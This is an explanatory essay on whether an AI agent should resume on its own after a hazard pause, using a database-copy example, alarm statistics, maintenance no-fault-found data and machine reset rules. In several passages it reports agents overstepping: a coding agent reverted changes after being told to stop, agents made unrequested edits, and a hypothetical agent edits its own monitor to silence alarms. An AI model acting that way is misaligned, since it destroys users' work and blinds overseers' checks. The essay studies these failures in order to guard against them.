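# Should an AI Agent Resume on Its Own After Pausing for a Detected Hazard?

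## What happens when an AI agent pauses for a hazard?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or moving equipment. Unlike a chatbot, it has tools for taking these actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it do things like run code, call outside software services or message other agents. An agent can do damage partway through a job because its actions change files, databases and physical objects, so developers give it ways to stop.

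A *pause* is a halt that keeps the task's state so that the work can continue later. Sometimes an agent pauses because something looks dangerous, and then the warning sign goes away. The agent could then resume by itself, wait for a person, or resume with less freedom than before. The choice matters in practice because agents increasingly work unattended. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The person who gave the instruction is probably still present if the agent halts after 45 seconds, but may well be away if it halts after 40 minutes.

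### A database copy that stops at batch 40

Suppose a company has an agent copy its customer records from an old database to a new one in 100 batches. After each batch, a program computes a checksum, a short number derived from data, for the records on both sides and compares the two. If the data differ, the checksums almost always differ too. The checksums match for the first 39 batches. At batch 40 the program reports mismatches, and the agent halts. Eleven minutes later the same checks pass, although nobody has touched anything.

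The *hazard* is a condition that could cause harm if the agent kept working. Here it would be a fault that garbles records in transit. The *monitor* is whatever watches for hazards: a sensor, a rule, a second model or the agent's own judgment. Here it is the checksum program, which checks only numbers and cannot detect the fault directly. Other monitors have the same limitation. In *Physical AI*, a survey of AI-controlled robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that a force sensor can detect an overload and a timestamp can reveal outdated information, but neither can verify that the robot has understood its task. Many monitors also need a threshold, which may produce more false alarms if set low and risks missing real failures if set high.

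An *alarm* is the monitor's report that a hazard may be present. An alarm can be false, but the absence of harm after the agent stops doesn't prove that it was, because stopping may have prevented the harm, as Gao and colleagues note. The agent never copied batch 41, so the company can't tell whether the copy would have been corrupted.

After an alarm, the agent halts only if some component has the authority to intervene, whether that is the agent itself or software that refuses to pass on its commands. The halt may also come late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of developer documentation, warns that its monitor runs alongside the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern. Stopping then doesn't undo the action. In the database example, some or all of batch 40 is already in the new database when the agent halts.

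The agent then needs a safe holding state. For the database copy, this could mean finishing or reversing the current write, releasing any locks on the tables and recording which batches passed. For a robot, reaching that state can take physical skill. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) covers what models that turn camera images and instructions into movements should do when they must stop while the gripper is holding something. In its tests, a trained fallback called SAFI kept the object in the gripper, on average 1.5 to 4.8 centimetres from where it had been, although letting go would also have counted as stopping.

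At minute eleven the company has a *cleared alarm*, which means the triggering signal has returned to normal. The definition doesn't require the hazard to have ended, because a monitor can show normal readings while the hazard continues.

After an AI agent pauses for a hazard, a person or a system must decide what it does next. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) treat detection as the trigger for a decision about whether to continue, from where, and how. They write a permitted continuation as a pair (*b*, *r*), where *b* is a saved state that current evidence and rules support as a starting point, and *r* is an action, such as retrying or replanning, that the rules allow from that state after the detected failure. If no such pair exists, the system must not continue automatically and must halt or call for help.

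In their example, an agent saves an approved version of a document (A) and then an exploratory edit (B), which fails a required check. A tool call then fails. Although B is newer, A is the latest saved state fit to resume from, provided its approval still applies. In the database case, batches 39 and 40 correspond to A and B, except that batch 40 failed its check and later passed it.

An agent that resumes from a sound state can still take a wrong next step. If it can't tell whether batch 40's rows arrived, sending them again might duplicate every customer in that batch, even if batch 39 is sound. A correct final result is also weak evidence that the agent was right to resume. Zhang and Liu stress that an agent can restart from a state it should have rejected, repair it along the way and deliver a correct result. Someone who checked only the finished document or migration would miss the mistake.

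The last stage is continued work, which begins with checking the current state. Another 2026 survey with the same main title, *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges*, describes a robot whose grip slips while it is uncapping a vial. Moving the arm back to its earlier position doesn't restore the earlier situation, since the cap may have shifted and the threads may be half undone. After a restart, the robot should compare its saved record of progress with the scene in front of it before it issues a new command. The database agent should likewise count the rows that are actually in the new database before it sends any more.

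### Safe is not the same as ready

Gao and colleagues distinguish three outcomes that are often grouped together as "recovery". *Safe-state recovery* removes the immediate hazard, *task recovery* restores the conditions for achieving the goal, and *task resumption* continues execution. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the next.

In the company's case, the halt largely achieved safe-state recovery, because no further records could go wrong once copying stopped. Task recovery also requires that the two databases agree on everything copied so far, that the connection holds, and that the agent's record of its progress matches what was actually copied. Task resumption means copying batch 41. The checks that passed at minute eleven are evidence for part of task recovery, but they don't show that the connection will hold for another sixty batches.

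Users of coding agents encounter the difference between these outcomes. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes from public bug reports about three such products. In one, a user of Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed a safety block and pressed Continue, which gave permission but did not remove whatever had caused the block. The logs contain 15 identical terminations, the last eight after four to eight seconds with no tool used.

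In another episode, a Codex user finished a job after an unexpected shutdown. Two restarts later, the newer conversation was gone and an old checkpoint had reappeared with a Continue button. The user didn't press it, because replaying the old step might have repeated work with real effects. Yan chose well-documented cases, so they show how such failures happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

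### Who or what stops the agent

An AI agent can stop because a person orders it to, because an external monitor triggers the stop, or because the agent itself decides to. The source of the stop affects who has the authority to lift it.

Pausing an agent by ordering it to stop is often not simple. A user of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had asked for. The agent stopped editing but then ran a command to revert its changes, without checking whether that would destroy unsaved work. Across Yan's 30 episodes, people's interventions contained the problem fully in 6, partly in 8 and not at all in 8. In the rest, people did not try to intervene or the outcome is unknown.

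Some designs specify what an agent does after a human interrupts it. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates apps through their screens. The agent ends its work at once if the user takes over the device or tells it to exit. The report has a separate label for a step that only the person can do, when the rest of the task can continue afterwards. In that case, the agent pauses, waits for the person to finish the step, and then resumes if possible.

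Some monitors run outside the agent. OpenAI describes one that reviews a long-running model's whole course of action, not just its latest step, for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. The checksum program is a much simpler external monitor.

Then there are the stops an agent starts itself. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, along with 500,000 human interruptions, and had Claude sort the reasons:

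| Why Claude stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical background it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was too slow, had stalled or was overdoing the work | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
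| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change requirements mid-task | 5% |

Few of these stops look like responses to danger. The closest are the 11% in which Claude stopped to get approval before acting, and even those could have been a courtesy. Hazard pauses are therefore probably a small share of the pauses a user sees, and they look much like the others. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. The company adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

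In the database example, the origin of the pause depends on what the checksum program does when it finds a mismatch. If it blocks the next batch, the pause came from an external monitor. If it only logs the mismatch, and the agent reads the log and decides to halt, the pause came from the agent's judgment.

### How a pause can end

Some stops end when their cause does, but a *latched stop* stays in force after its alarm clears, until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it is a *reset*, which permits a restart without causing one. For example, the red emergency button on a machine locks when a worker hits it. Twisting it free is the reset, and the machine should still stand idle until someone presses start. OpenAI's documentation describes a stricter procedure for conversations that its misalignment monitor has stopped. Developers should send no further actions and should not retry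 the blocked work automatically, and someone responsible should compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do. There is no general way to resume the conversation, so this is close to a latched stop without a reset.

*Automatic resumption* means continuing after a pause with no human decision. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a robot that does this. When its camera-based monitor detects an anomaly, the robot pauses for a fixed number of seconds. If the anomaly persists, the robot shifts its position slightly at random. If that fails, it returns to a promising starting position and tries again. The small shift also helps against false alarms because it gives the camera a slightly different view, whereas the monitor may repeat its mistake if the robot only waits.

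*Re-authorization* is a person's explicit decision that a paused agent may continue. *Reduced autonomy* means continuing with fewer permissions, smaller steps or closer checking than before the pause. For example, an agent with fewer permissions might read files freely but have to ask before changing any. Claude Code starts with these settings, according to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*.

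In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI on an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways during limited use. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under continued monitoring. People ended that pause after making changes, whereas in the database example nobody has changed anything.

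### Three answers for batch 40

The agent could resume by itself. The best short argument for this is that the condition that stopped it no longer holds, and a person called in to review would see the same passing checks as the agent.

The agent could wait for re-authorization. Nobody knows why the mismatches appeared or went away, and a person can look into causes that the checksum program doesn't measure before the agent processes sixty more batches.

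The agent could instead continue with reduced autonomy, perhaps by copying one small batch into a separate test table and comparing every row. This keeps some work moving, limits the damage if a fault remains, and produces evidence that neither waiting nor continuing as before would. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a similar range of responses in robotics, from full handoff to a human, through light human correction, to a robot that diagnoses the failure and resumes on its own.

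Each answer risks one of two errors. *Premature resumption* is continuing while the hazard is still present, and a *needless wait* is staying paused when continuing would have been safe. *SCOPE-DT* (2026) measures both in simulated incidents involving agents that work through digital twins (software models of physical systems). Suspending everything never restored normal authority too early, but it restored it an average of 28.98 seconds later than necessary. A targeted method, which restricted only the affected parts, reduced that delay to 4.20 seconds but restored authority too early in 0.93% of cases. Cruder ways of isolating the problem were both slower and more often premature than the targeted method, so reducing one error doesn't always increase the other. However, the simulation drew restoration times from a separate recovery model for each method, so the differences partly reflect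 its designers' assumptions.

Waiting can also do harm. Gao and colleagues observe that a legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic compares the model to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through, because incomplete actions can cause more harm than finishing or never starting. Anthropic also writes that a pause on its own orders is "rarely going to be harmful". The two statements are compatible, but a half-finished migration may well be one of the rare harmful cases. The company may have blocked changes to the old database to keep the copy consistent, leaving customers unable to place orders or correct addresses until the copy is complete. Eleven minutes of this would be a nuisance, but if the only person who can approve a restart is asleep until eight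 in the morning, the service will be down all night unless the agent can put the old database back into use while it waits.

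## Does a cleared alarm mean the hazard is gone?

A cleared alarm doesn't necessarily mean the hazard is gone. The alarm may have been false, or the hazard may have been real and ended. But an alarm can also clear while the hazard remains, because the hazard is intermittent, stopping suppressed the symptom, the monitor failed, or someone changed what the monitor detects. At minute eleven the company can't tell which of these six things happened to its database copy, because the checksum program would report a match in every case.

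### Why batch 40 might pass

Suppose the checksum program reads rows from both databases over the same network connection the agent uses for copying. A fault in that connection can then cause a mismatch even if both databases hold the right data, and a later check can pass without any repair.

The simplest explanation is a false alarm. The program might have read batch 40 before the new database finished saving it, and compared complete records with incomplete ones. In that case, the data was never at risk, and the agent can safely copy batch 41.

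An alarm may also clear because a real hazard ended. For example, a nightly backup might have overloaded a network switch, which garbled records as they were copied until the backup finished. Copying is then safe again, but a hazard's effects can continue after it ends. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025) reports that elevated errors in the DynamoDB database service ended at 2:40 a.m. during an October 2025 incident. Load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, then had connection errors from 5:30 a.m. until 2:09 p.m. Someone watching only the database's error rate would have declared the incident over more than eleven hours early.

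An alarm can clear while an intermittent hazard is still present. For example, a cable with a loose connector might garble a few records an hour and work perfectly in between. A check made between two of these episodes would pass even though the connector is still loose.

Stopping can also make the symptom disappear. Perhaps the switch garbles data only when it is hot, and it gets hot only when the agent copies at full speed. When the agent halts, the switch cools, and a check that fetches a single batch won't heat it enough to trigger the fault. The fault will return if the agent resumes, so an agent that resumes automatically could repeat this cycle all night, adding some bad records each time.

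The alarm may have cleared because the monitor failed. The checksum program, for example, might have lost its connection to the new database and reported zero mismatches because it had no rows to compare.

Finally, someone may have changed what the monitor detects. An administrator might have excluded a troublesome column from the comparison. If the agent can edit the checksum program, it might have excluded the column itself, perhaps because it assumed the mismatch was a harmless formatting difference. In that case, "nobody has touched anything" would rule out only changes made by people.

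### How much a clear reading lowers the risk

A calculation shows how much the meaning of a cleared alarm depends on why it cleared. The inputs are made up for illustration. A monitor runs 10,000 checks, and a hazard is present in 2% of them. The monitor fires on 90% of hazards and 5% of safe states. Half of the real hazards persist through the pause.

| Stage | Hazard present | Safe | Chance of a hazard |
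|---|---|---|---|
| All checks | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% |
| The monitor fires | 180 | 490 | 26.9% |
| The pause ends, before a new reading | 90 | 580 | 13.4% |
| Clear reading, 10% miss rate | 9 | 551 | 1.6% |
| Clear reading, 80% miss rate | 72 | 551 | 11.6% |

The monitor fires on 90% of the 200 hazards, which gives 180 true alarms, and on 5% of the 9,800 safe states, which gives 490 false ones. The chance that an alarm signals a real hazard is therefore 180 / (180 + 490), or 26.9%. Most alarms are false even though the monitor is fairly accurate, because safe states are much more common than hazards.

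During the pause, 90 of the 180 hazards end and 90 persist. The 90 that ended and the 490 false alarms make 580 safe cases. The monitor then takes a second reading. It still gives a false alarm in 5% of safe cases, so 551 of the 580 read clear. If it misses 10% of the persisting hazards, 9 of the 90 also read clear. The chance that a hazard remains after a clear reading is then 9 / (9 + 551), or 1.6%.

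If stopping hides the symptom, the monitor will miss far more. With a miss rate of 80%, 72 of the 90 persisting hazards read clear, and the chance becomes 72 / (72 + 551), or 11.6%. In general, for a miss rate $m$:

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{alarm, then clear}) = \frac{90m}{90m + 551}$$

A failed monitor that would read clear whatever happened provides no information, so the chance stays at 13.4%. A reading that the stop itself has compromised is therefore barely better than no reading.

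After a routine pass with no preceding alarm, the chance of a missed hazard is 20 / (20 + 9,310), or 0.2%. Even at 1.6%, batch 41 would start with more than seven times that risk, although the latest check looks exactly like the one after batch 39. Whether 1.6% or 11.6% is low enough to continue depends on how much harm a corrupted batch would do compared with a night's wait.

### Why more clear readings may not help

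Running the check again works well if the monitor's errors are independent. With a 10% miss rate, a second clear reading leaves 0.9 hazardous cases and about 523 safe ones, so the chance that the hazard is still present falls from 1.6% to 0.2%.

Now suppose the 72 hazards read clear because the agent had stopped. It is still stopped for the repeat reading, so all 72 read clear again. The chance that a hazard remains after a clear reading rises slightly, from 11.6% to 12.1%, because a few safe cases set off new false alarms and no longer count as clear.

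Errors can also be partly shared, and there is a formula for how much this costs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models used as judges, each of which decides which of two responses is better. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

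In their main test, ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 carried about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. However many judges are added, the effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average correlation. By the same arithmetic, if the errors in one monitor's readings have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred readings are worth just under two independent ones. The formula describes how much information is lost, but the researchers caution that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

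The result matters when the monitor is a language model and the company wants a second opinion from another one. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more of their errors. It also found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, whereas the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were about as correlated across companies as within one.

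Variety among the judges helped more than their number. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker, openly available models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But agreement can't expose an error that every judge makes consistently because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, such an error produces no contradiction to find.

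Testing the suspected cause gives stronger evidence than a quiet monitor because the test creates the conditions in which the fault should appear. If the company suspects the hot switch, the agent can copy known records into a test table at full speed, for long enough to heat the switch, and compare every row. If this restores the monitor's original 10% miss rate, only about 7 of the 72 hidden hazards would still go undetected, against 523 safe cases, and the chance that a hazard remains would fall from 11.6% to 1.4%. Another reading of the idle connection would have left that chance at 12.1%.

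The test checks only the suspected cause. If the actual cause is a loose connector that fails when someone walks past the cabinet, running the switch hot for an hour may not reveal it. The monitor is also worth testing. Someone can put a deliberately wrong record in the test table and see whether the checksum program reports it. If it doesn't, a clean result on batch 40 is no evidence that the batch is correct.

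### What happens to faults that nobody can reproduce

Maintenance engineers have dealt with cleared alarms for decades. A pilot reports a fault, a technician removes the suspect unit, and the unit works perfectly on the test bench. The technician records "no fault found" and the unit goes back into service. Khan, Phillips and colleagues (2014), in *No Fault Found events in maintenance engineering Part 1*, reviewed 154 papers on the problem and collected rates from several industries:

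- British Airways audited its component removals in 1992, when it was removing about 8,000 items a month. Workshops found no fault in 14% of components, and in 30% of certain avionics (aircraft electronics).
- In 1998, 10% of all Royal Air Force aircraft had reported faults that ended with this label.
- About 63% of mobile phones returned as faulty in the UK had no detectable fault.
- On railways, the label accounted for 11.3% of faults in the machines that move the points.

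These figures count failures to reproduce a fault, so they mix working units with units whose fault the test missed. Many of the phones may have worked properly but had confusing menus. The rates can also be too low, because staff don't always record "no fault found". Hockley and Lacey (2017), in *A research study of no fault found in the Royal Air Force*, gave questionnaires to more than 70 maintenance staff from seven aircraft fleets, then interviewed them, and found that staff sometimes wrote phrases such as "tested satis" instead.

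Finding out how many units had a hidden fault requires a better test. The US Navy used a tester that monitors all circuits continuously to check five generator-unit chassis that had already passed as ready for use. It found intermittent faults in four of them (Gardner, 2015, *Navy's First Intermittent Fault Detection & Isolation System (IFDIS)*). This is the closest parallel to batch 40, since conventional tests had cleared every unit, but five is a tiny sample.

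*The Intermittent Testing Void* (Anderson, 2015) reports a larger example from a US Air Force depot. Standard testers failed to detect the problem in a radar unit from F-16 fighters 51% of the time. Continuous testing of more than 400 of these units found intermittent faults in over 60%. The average operating time between depot repairs rose from 290 to 926 hours. Anderson's company makes the continuous tester, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other improvements. Still, a threefold increase is hard to explain if most of the faults were not real.

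Baker and Huby (2019), in *No Fault Found or More Correctly, Fault NOT Found*, describe units that had been through the workshop so often that the US military set them aside as unrepairable. Continuous testing found intermittent faults in nearly all of them. The rate can't be applied to ordinary units, because these had the worst repair histories. Baker and Huby also have a possible conflict of interest, because their company helped develop a portable version of the tester. But the result does show that a unit can pass tests repeatedly and still be faulty.

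Standard tests miss many intermittent faults, partly because many of these tests check one circuit at a time and average their measurements, which smooths out a brief interruption. In an example on Gardner's slides, a conventional tester watches a circuit for only about 4% of the time. Staff told Hockley and Lacey that ground tests also can't reproduce the temperature, vibration and altitude of flight, a problem similar to that of the cool switch. In *No Fault Found events in maintenance engineering Part 2* (2014), Khan and colleagues cite an aerospace survey that ranked intermittent faults as the leading cause of no-fault-found cases, and note that such a fault often lies dormant until the part is back in use.

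Computers offer much larger numbers. Nightingale, Douceur and Orgovan (2011), in *Cycles, Cells and Platters*, analyzed crash records from about 950,000 volunteers' PCs over eight months. A PC could send a report only if it recovered from the crash, so every reported crash was followed by an apparent return to normal. These are the results for machines with at least five days of running time:

| Source of crash | Chance of a first crash | Chance of a second after one | Chance of a third after two | Share of repeats within 10 days of running time |
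|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 1 in 330 | 1 in 3.3 | 1 in 1.8 | 84% |
| Memory | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 9.0 | 1 in 2.2 | 94% |
| Disk | 1 in 470 | 1 in 3.4 | 1 in 1.9 | 86% |

One processor crash made another about a hundred times as likely. The researchers estimated that 39% of the machines with a processor or disk crash had a lasting intermittent fault, as did 19% of those with a memory crash. Replacing half with 39% as the share of hazards that persist would lower the earlier results from 1.6% to 1.2% and from 11.6% to 9.0%. Persistence matters, but in this example much less than whether the stop hides the symptom.

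An alarm can clear repeatedly while the fault behind it remains, as happened before AirAsia Flight 8501 crashed in December 2014, killing 162 people. AINonline's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015) reports that Indonesian investigators traced the events to a cracked solder joint in the units that limit rudder movement. Maintenance records listed 23 problems with these units that year, and the aircraft kept returning to service. On the last flight, the units triggered four alerts in fourteen and a half minutes. After the fourth, the flight recorder indicated that a circuit breaker had been reset, interrupting power to the computer that manages the rudder. DW's *AirAsia final report blames crew, computer fault* (2015) reports that the investigators blamed both the fault and the crew's response.

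The same problem arises in software testing. A *flaky* test passes on some runs and fails on others, even when the program hasn't changed. When a test fails on Google's Chromium browser project, the system reruns it up to five times, and if it passes once, the failure doesn't block the new version. Haben, Habchi and colleagues studied 10,000 consecutive builds in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023). They found that tests that had been flaky at some time revealed more than a third of the faults introduced by changes. The researchers counted a fault as real only if every rerun failed, so they couldn't measure how many real faults a passing rerun had concealed. But their result is a good reason not to dismiss the checksum program's next alarm just because its last one was false.

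An alarm that won't clear can also be false. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites an experiment in which rerunning confirmed only 23% of flaky failures as flaky.

Nobody seems to know how often "no fault found" labels across industry hide dangerous faults. *No fault found*, a review of 169 articles published between 1982 and 2020, concluded that researchers have given too little attention to risk analysis.

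### Quiet periods and stricter clearing thresholds

Two safeguards can stop an agent from resuming at the first clear reading. A *minimum quiet period* requires the monitor to read normal continuously for a set time. A *separate clearing threshold* requires the signal to improve well beyond the level that triggered the alarm. For example, a temperature alarm might fire at 80°C and clear only below 70°C, a gap engineers call hysteresis.

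A quiet period and a separate threshold for resuming both help when an alarm keeps switching on and off. During the AWS disruption, according to Panto's *Inside AWS Latest Outage*, some new servers failed their health checks because their network settings hadn't fully arrived. The load balancers removed them and put them back when the checks passed, and AWS eventually turned off the automatic switching. A quiet period would keep a server out until it had been passing its checks for a while. A separate threshold helps when a measurement hovers around the alarm level and tiny changes would otherwise stop and restart the work repeatedly.

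A quiet period will miss a fault if the gap before it recurs is longer than the period. If a fault occurs at random, on average once every $T$ minutes, the chance that it doesn't recur for $q$ minutes is $e^{-q/T}$. A fault that garbles records about once an hour has an 83% chance of not recurring for eleven minutes. To lower that chance to 10%, the company would have to wait 138 minutes. Real faults can be less regular. Nightingale and colleagues found that crashes don't follow this random pattern, and even a quiet period of ten days of running time would have missed 16% of the repeat processor crashes in their data.

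They also counted only running time, leaving out the hours when a machine was asleep. An agent should measure a quiet period the same way. If a switch fails only during copying, ten minutes of full-speed test copying could reveal more than two hours without an alarm while the copy is halted, which reveal nothing about the switch.

A stricter clearing threshold has the same weakness, because an idle switch may cool to 40°C and meet any reasonable limit. It also doesn't help much with a yes-or-no signal. If a single mismatch triggers the alarm, the only passing result is already zero mismatches, so the company would have to apply the threshold to something else, such as the share of network packets that need resending. A stricter threshold can also miss intermittent faults, since a loose connector may give perfect readings between failures.

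Neither safeguard detects a broken or altered monitor. A checksum program that compares no rows will report zero mismatches however long the quiet period lasts. The company can address this by starting the quiet period only after the program has caught a planted error, and by preventing the agent from editing the program or its settings. Formal rules for returning control can add conditions, but they also depend on a working monitor.

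## What do machine safety rules require before a restart?

Machine safety rules generally treat clearing a stop and starting the machine as separate steps. They allow some machines to restart without a person starting them, depending on what harm the restart could cause and how well the machine detects people.

### Reset and restart in European law

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains the requirements for restarting a machine. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, new machines fall under the 2006 directive it replaces.

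Under section 1.2.3, a machine may start only when someone deliberately operates a control meant for that purpose. The same rule applies to restarting after a stoppage, "whatever the cause". Under section 1.2.4.3, an emergency stop command stays in force until someone deliberately releases the emergency stop button. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, but "only permit restarting".

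Keeping the release of an emergency stop separate from the restart protects people whom the person at the button can't see. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a large machine with 20 emergency stop devices, each of which halts all 50 drives. A worker who releases one device may know that the problem there is over, but not whether a colleague at the far end has since reached into the machine. If the release also started the drives, the colleague could lose a hand.

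Section 1.2.3 makes an exception for machines in automatic mode, which may restart after a stoppage without anyone's intervention, provided this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. For example, a packing line that halted because it ran out of boxes might start again when more arrive, if fences keep people away from its moving parts. The automatic restart is acceptable because of the fences, not because the boxes have arrived. By the same standard, the passing checksums at batch 40 wouldn't be enough. The company would have to show that copying batch 41 can't cause harm.

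Under Section 1.2.6, a machine must not start unexpectedly when its power or network connection fails or returns, and it must still stop if someone has already given a stop command. Without this rule, a machine could restart while a worker is reaching in to free a part that jammed during a power cut. A network failure could also delay an operator's start command until the connection returns ten minutes later, when someone is standing beside the machine.

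Movable guards follow the same pattern. An interlock detects whether a guard is closed. It must stop the machine when the guard opens and prevent a start until the guard closes. Closing the guard doesn't have to start the machine. ANSI's *ISO 13849-1:2023*, an introduction to the main international standard for machine safety controls, gives "closing the guard does not restart the machine" as an example of a safety function.

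### How a manual reset works

The current edition of that standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), updated the requirements for safety functions. A comparison table by IBF, a company that makes machine safety software, shows that manual reset moved from clause 5.2.2 to 5.2.2.3, followed by a clause on restart. The older wording, under the heading *5.2.2 Manual reset function*, requires a machine to stay stopped after a safeguard has triggered until conditions are safe for restarting. If the risk assessment calls for a manual reset as well, these conditions apply:

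- A person must perform the reset deliberately, using a separate, manually operated device.
- The reset must work only if all safety functions and safeguards are working.
- It must not start any motion or create a hazard by itself. It only prepares the control system to accept a separate start command.
- It must take effect when the person lets go of the button, not when they press it.
- The reset equipment must be reliable enough not to weaken the safeguard it resets.

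The reset requires letting go of the button because, if pressing were enough, a jammed or taped-down button could reset every stop the moment the alarm cleared. The documentation for PLCnext, a family of industrial controllers, describes the required signal as a falling edge, meaning a change from on to off, which a button that stays down never produces.

A manual reset isn't always necessary. If a machine's opening is only large enough for an arm and a sensor covers all of it, a clear reading means that no part of anyone is inside. If the opening is large enough to walk through, a person could be past the sensor and still inside when it reads clear, so a manual reset is needed.

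### Why it matters where the reset button is

Many machines stand behind a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when someone breaks one. The curtain detects a person only while they are breaking a beam, so the alarm clears once a worker has stepped through, even though the worker is now standing next to the machine.

The older reset clause therefore places the button outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside. The button must also be out of reach of anyone in the zone. In Controls, Drives & Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025), Markus Erdorf of the sensor maker Leuze explains that the standard on positioning safeguards used to state only this principle. Its 2024 edition requires designers to calculate how far away the button must be.

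If something blocks the view of the zone, the reset clause requires a special procedure. In one such procedure, a worker walks into the zone, checks behind the obstruction, presses a button there, then walks out and presses a second button. The worker has limited time to reach the second button, because the check becomes less reliable as time passes.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft standard about people who can get their whole body into a guarded area, lists other measures, including sensors that detect people throughout the area, obstacles that leave no room to stand there, functions that block a reset, and warnings before a start. European Union law requires that the operator be able to make sure the danger zone is empty, or that the control system prevent a start while someone is inside. The designer may rely on a warning sound or light only if neither is possible, and people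 must then have time to leave or prevent the start.

Workers can't tell whether a motionless robot is dangerous just by looking at it, because it may have finished its job or may be waiting for a signal. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, notes in its technical manual that robot programs often include movements so rare that workers may not expect them.

### When a robot may resume by itself

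Some industrial robots share their workspace with people and would be almost useless if they needed a manual reset every time someone came near. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for such robots, allowed a robot that had stopped for a person to resume by itself once the person left the shared space. Under a method called speed and separation monitoring, the robot could resume with the person still in the space, as long as it kept a protective distance.

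According to IBF's *The new standards for industrial robots*, ISO 10218-2:2025 absorbed the specification and kept this method as one of three types of collaboration. The 2025 robot standards also changed the requirements for restart interlocks and resets. In September 2026 the European Union recognized the standards under the 2006 directive, so manufacturers who follow them are presumed to meet the legal requirements the standards cover.

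The protective distance has to leave enough room for the robot to stop before it reaches the person. As *Physical AI*, the survey by Gao and colleagues, explains, it accounts for movement, reaction and stopping times, intrusion and uncertainty. A simplified version is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C + Z$$

where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the human and the robot, $t_r$ is the reaction time of the sensors and controls, $t_s$ is the time the robot takes to stop, and $d_s$ is how far it moves while stopping. $C$ allows for a hand reaching past the point of detection, and $Z$ for measurement error.

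Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person walks 0.64 metres in that time, while the robot travels 0.10 metres before it starts to brake and 0.15 metres as it stops. Adding 0.2 metres for reach and 0.1 metres for error gives a required distance of 1.19 metres.

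This calculation is misleading when the robot is stopped, because at zero speed the formula gives a separation distance of only 0.46 metres. A robot that used its current speed might therefore restart with a person half a metre away, then have to stop again as soon as it sped up. It should use the speed it is about to reach. The idle network switch in the database example has the same problem.

An automatic restart also requires sensors that detect every person in the space, including someone crouching or standing still, within the reaction time that the calculation assumes. If the sensors fail, the robot must remain stopped. European Union law requires protective devices to prevent moving parts from starting, or to stop them, when one of the devices' components is missing or fails.

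The robot standards also set a default reliability for each safety function. IBF lists "performance level d" for the protective stop, which halts a robot when, for example, someone comes too close. According to Hauke and colleagues, this level allows between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million. That is one in roughly 114 to 1,140 years of continuous operation. Designers can choose a different level after a more detailed risk assessment.

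Even with perfect sensors, a robot may not be ready to continue its task. Gao and colleagues describe a robot that puts down a mug because it is not allowed to enter a restricted area. Before it acts again, the system must check whether the area is clear, whether the mug is stable, and what remains of the goal. If a person left the area, that would settle only the first question.

### Process plants and burners

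Chemical plants and refineries use automatic shutdowns called trips. For example, if the pressure in a reactor gets too high, a safety system closes the feed valve. The pressure then falls because the valve is closed. If the valve reopened as soon as the reading returned to normal, the pressure could climb again, and the cycle could repeat until something broke.

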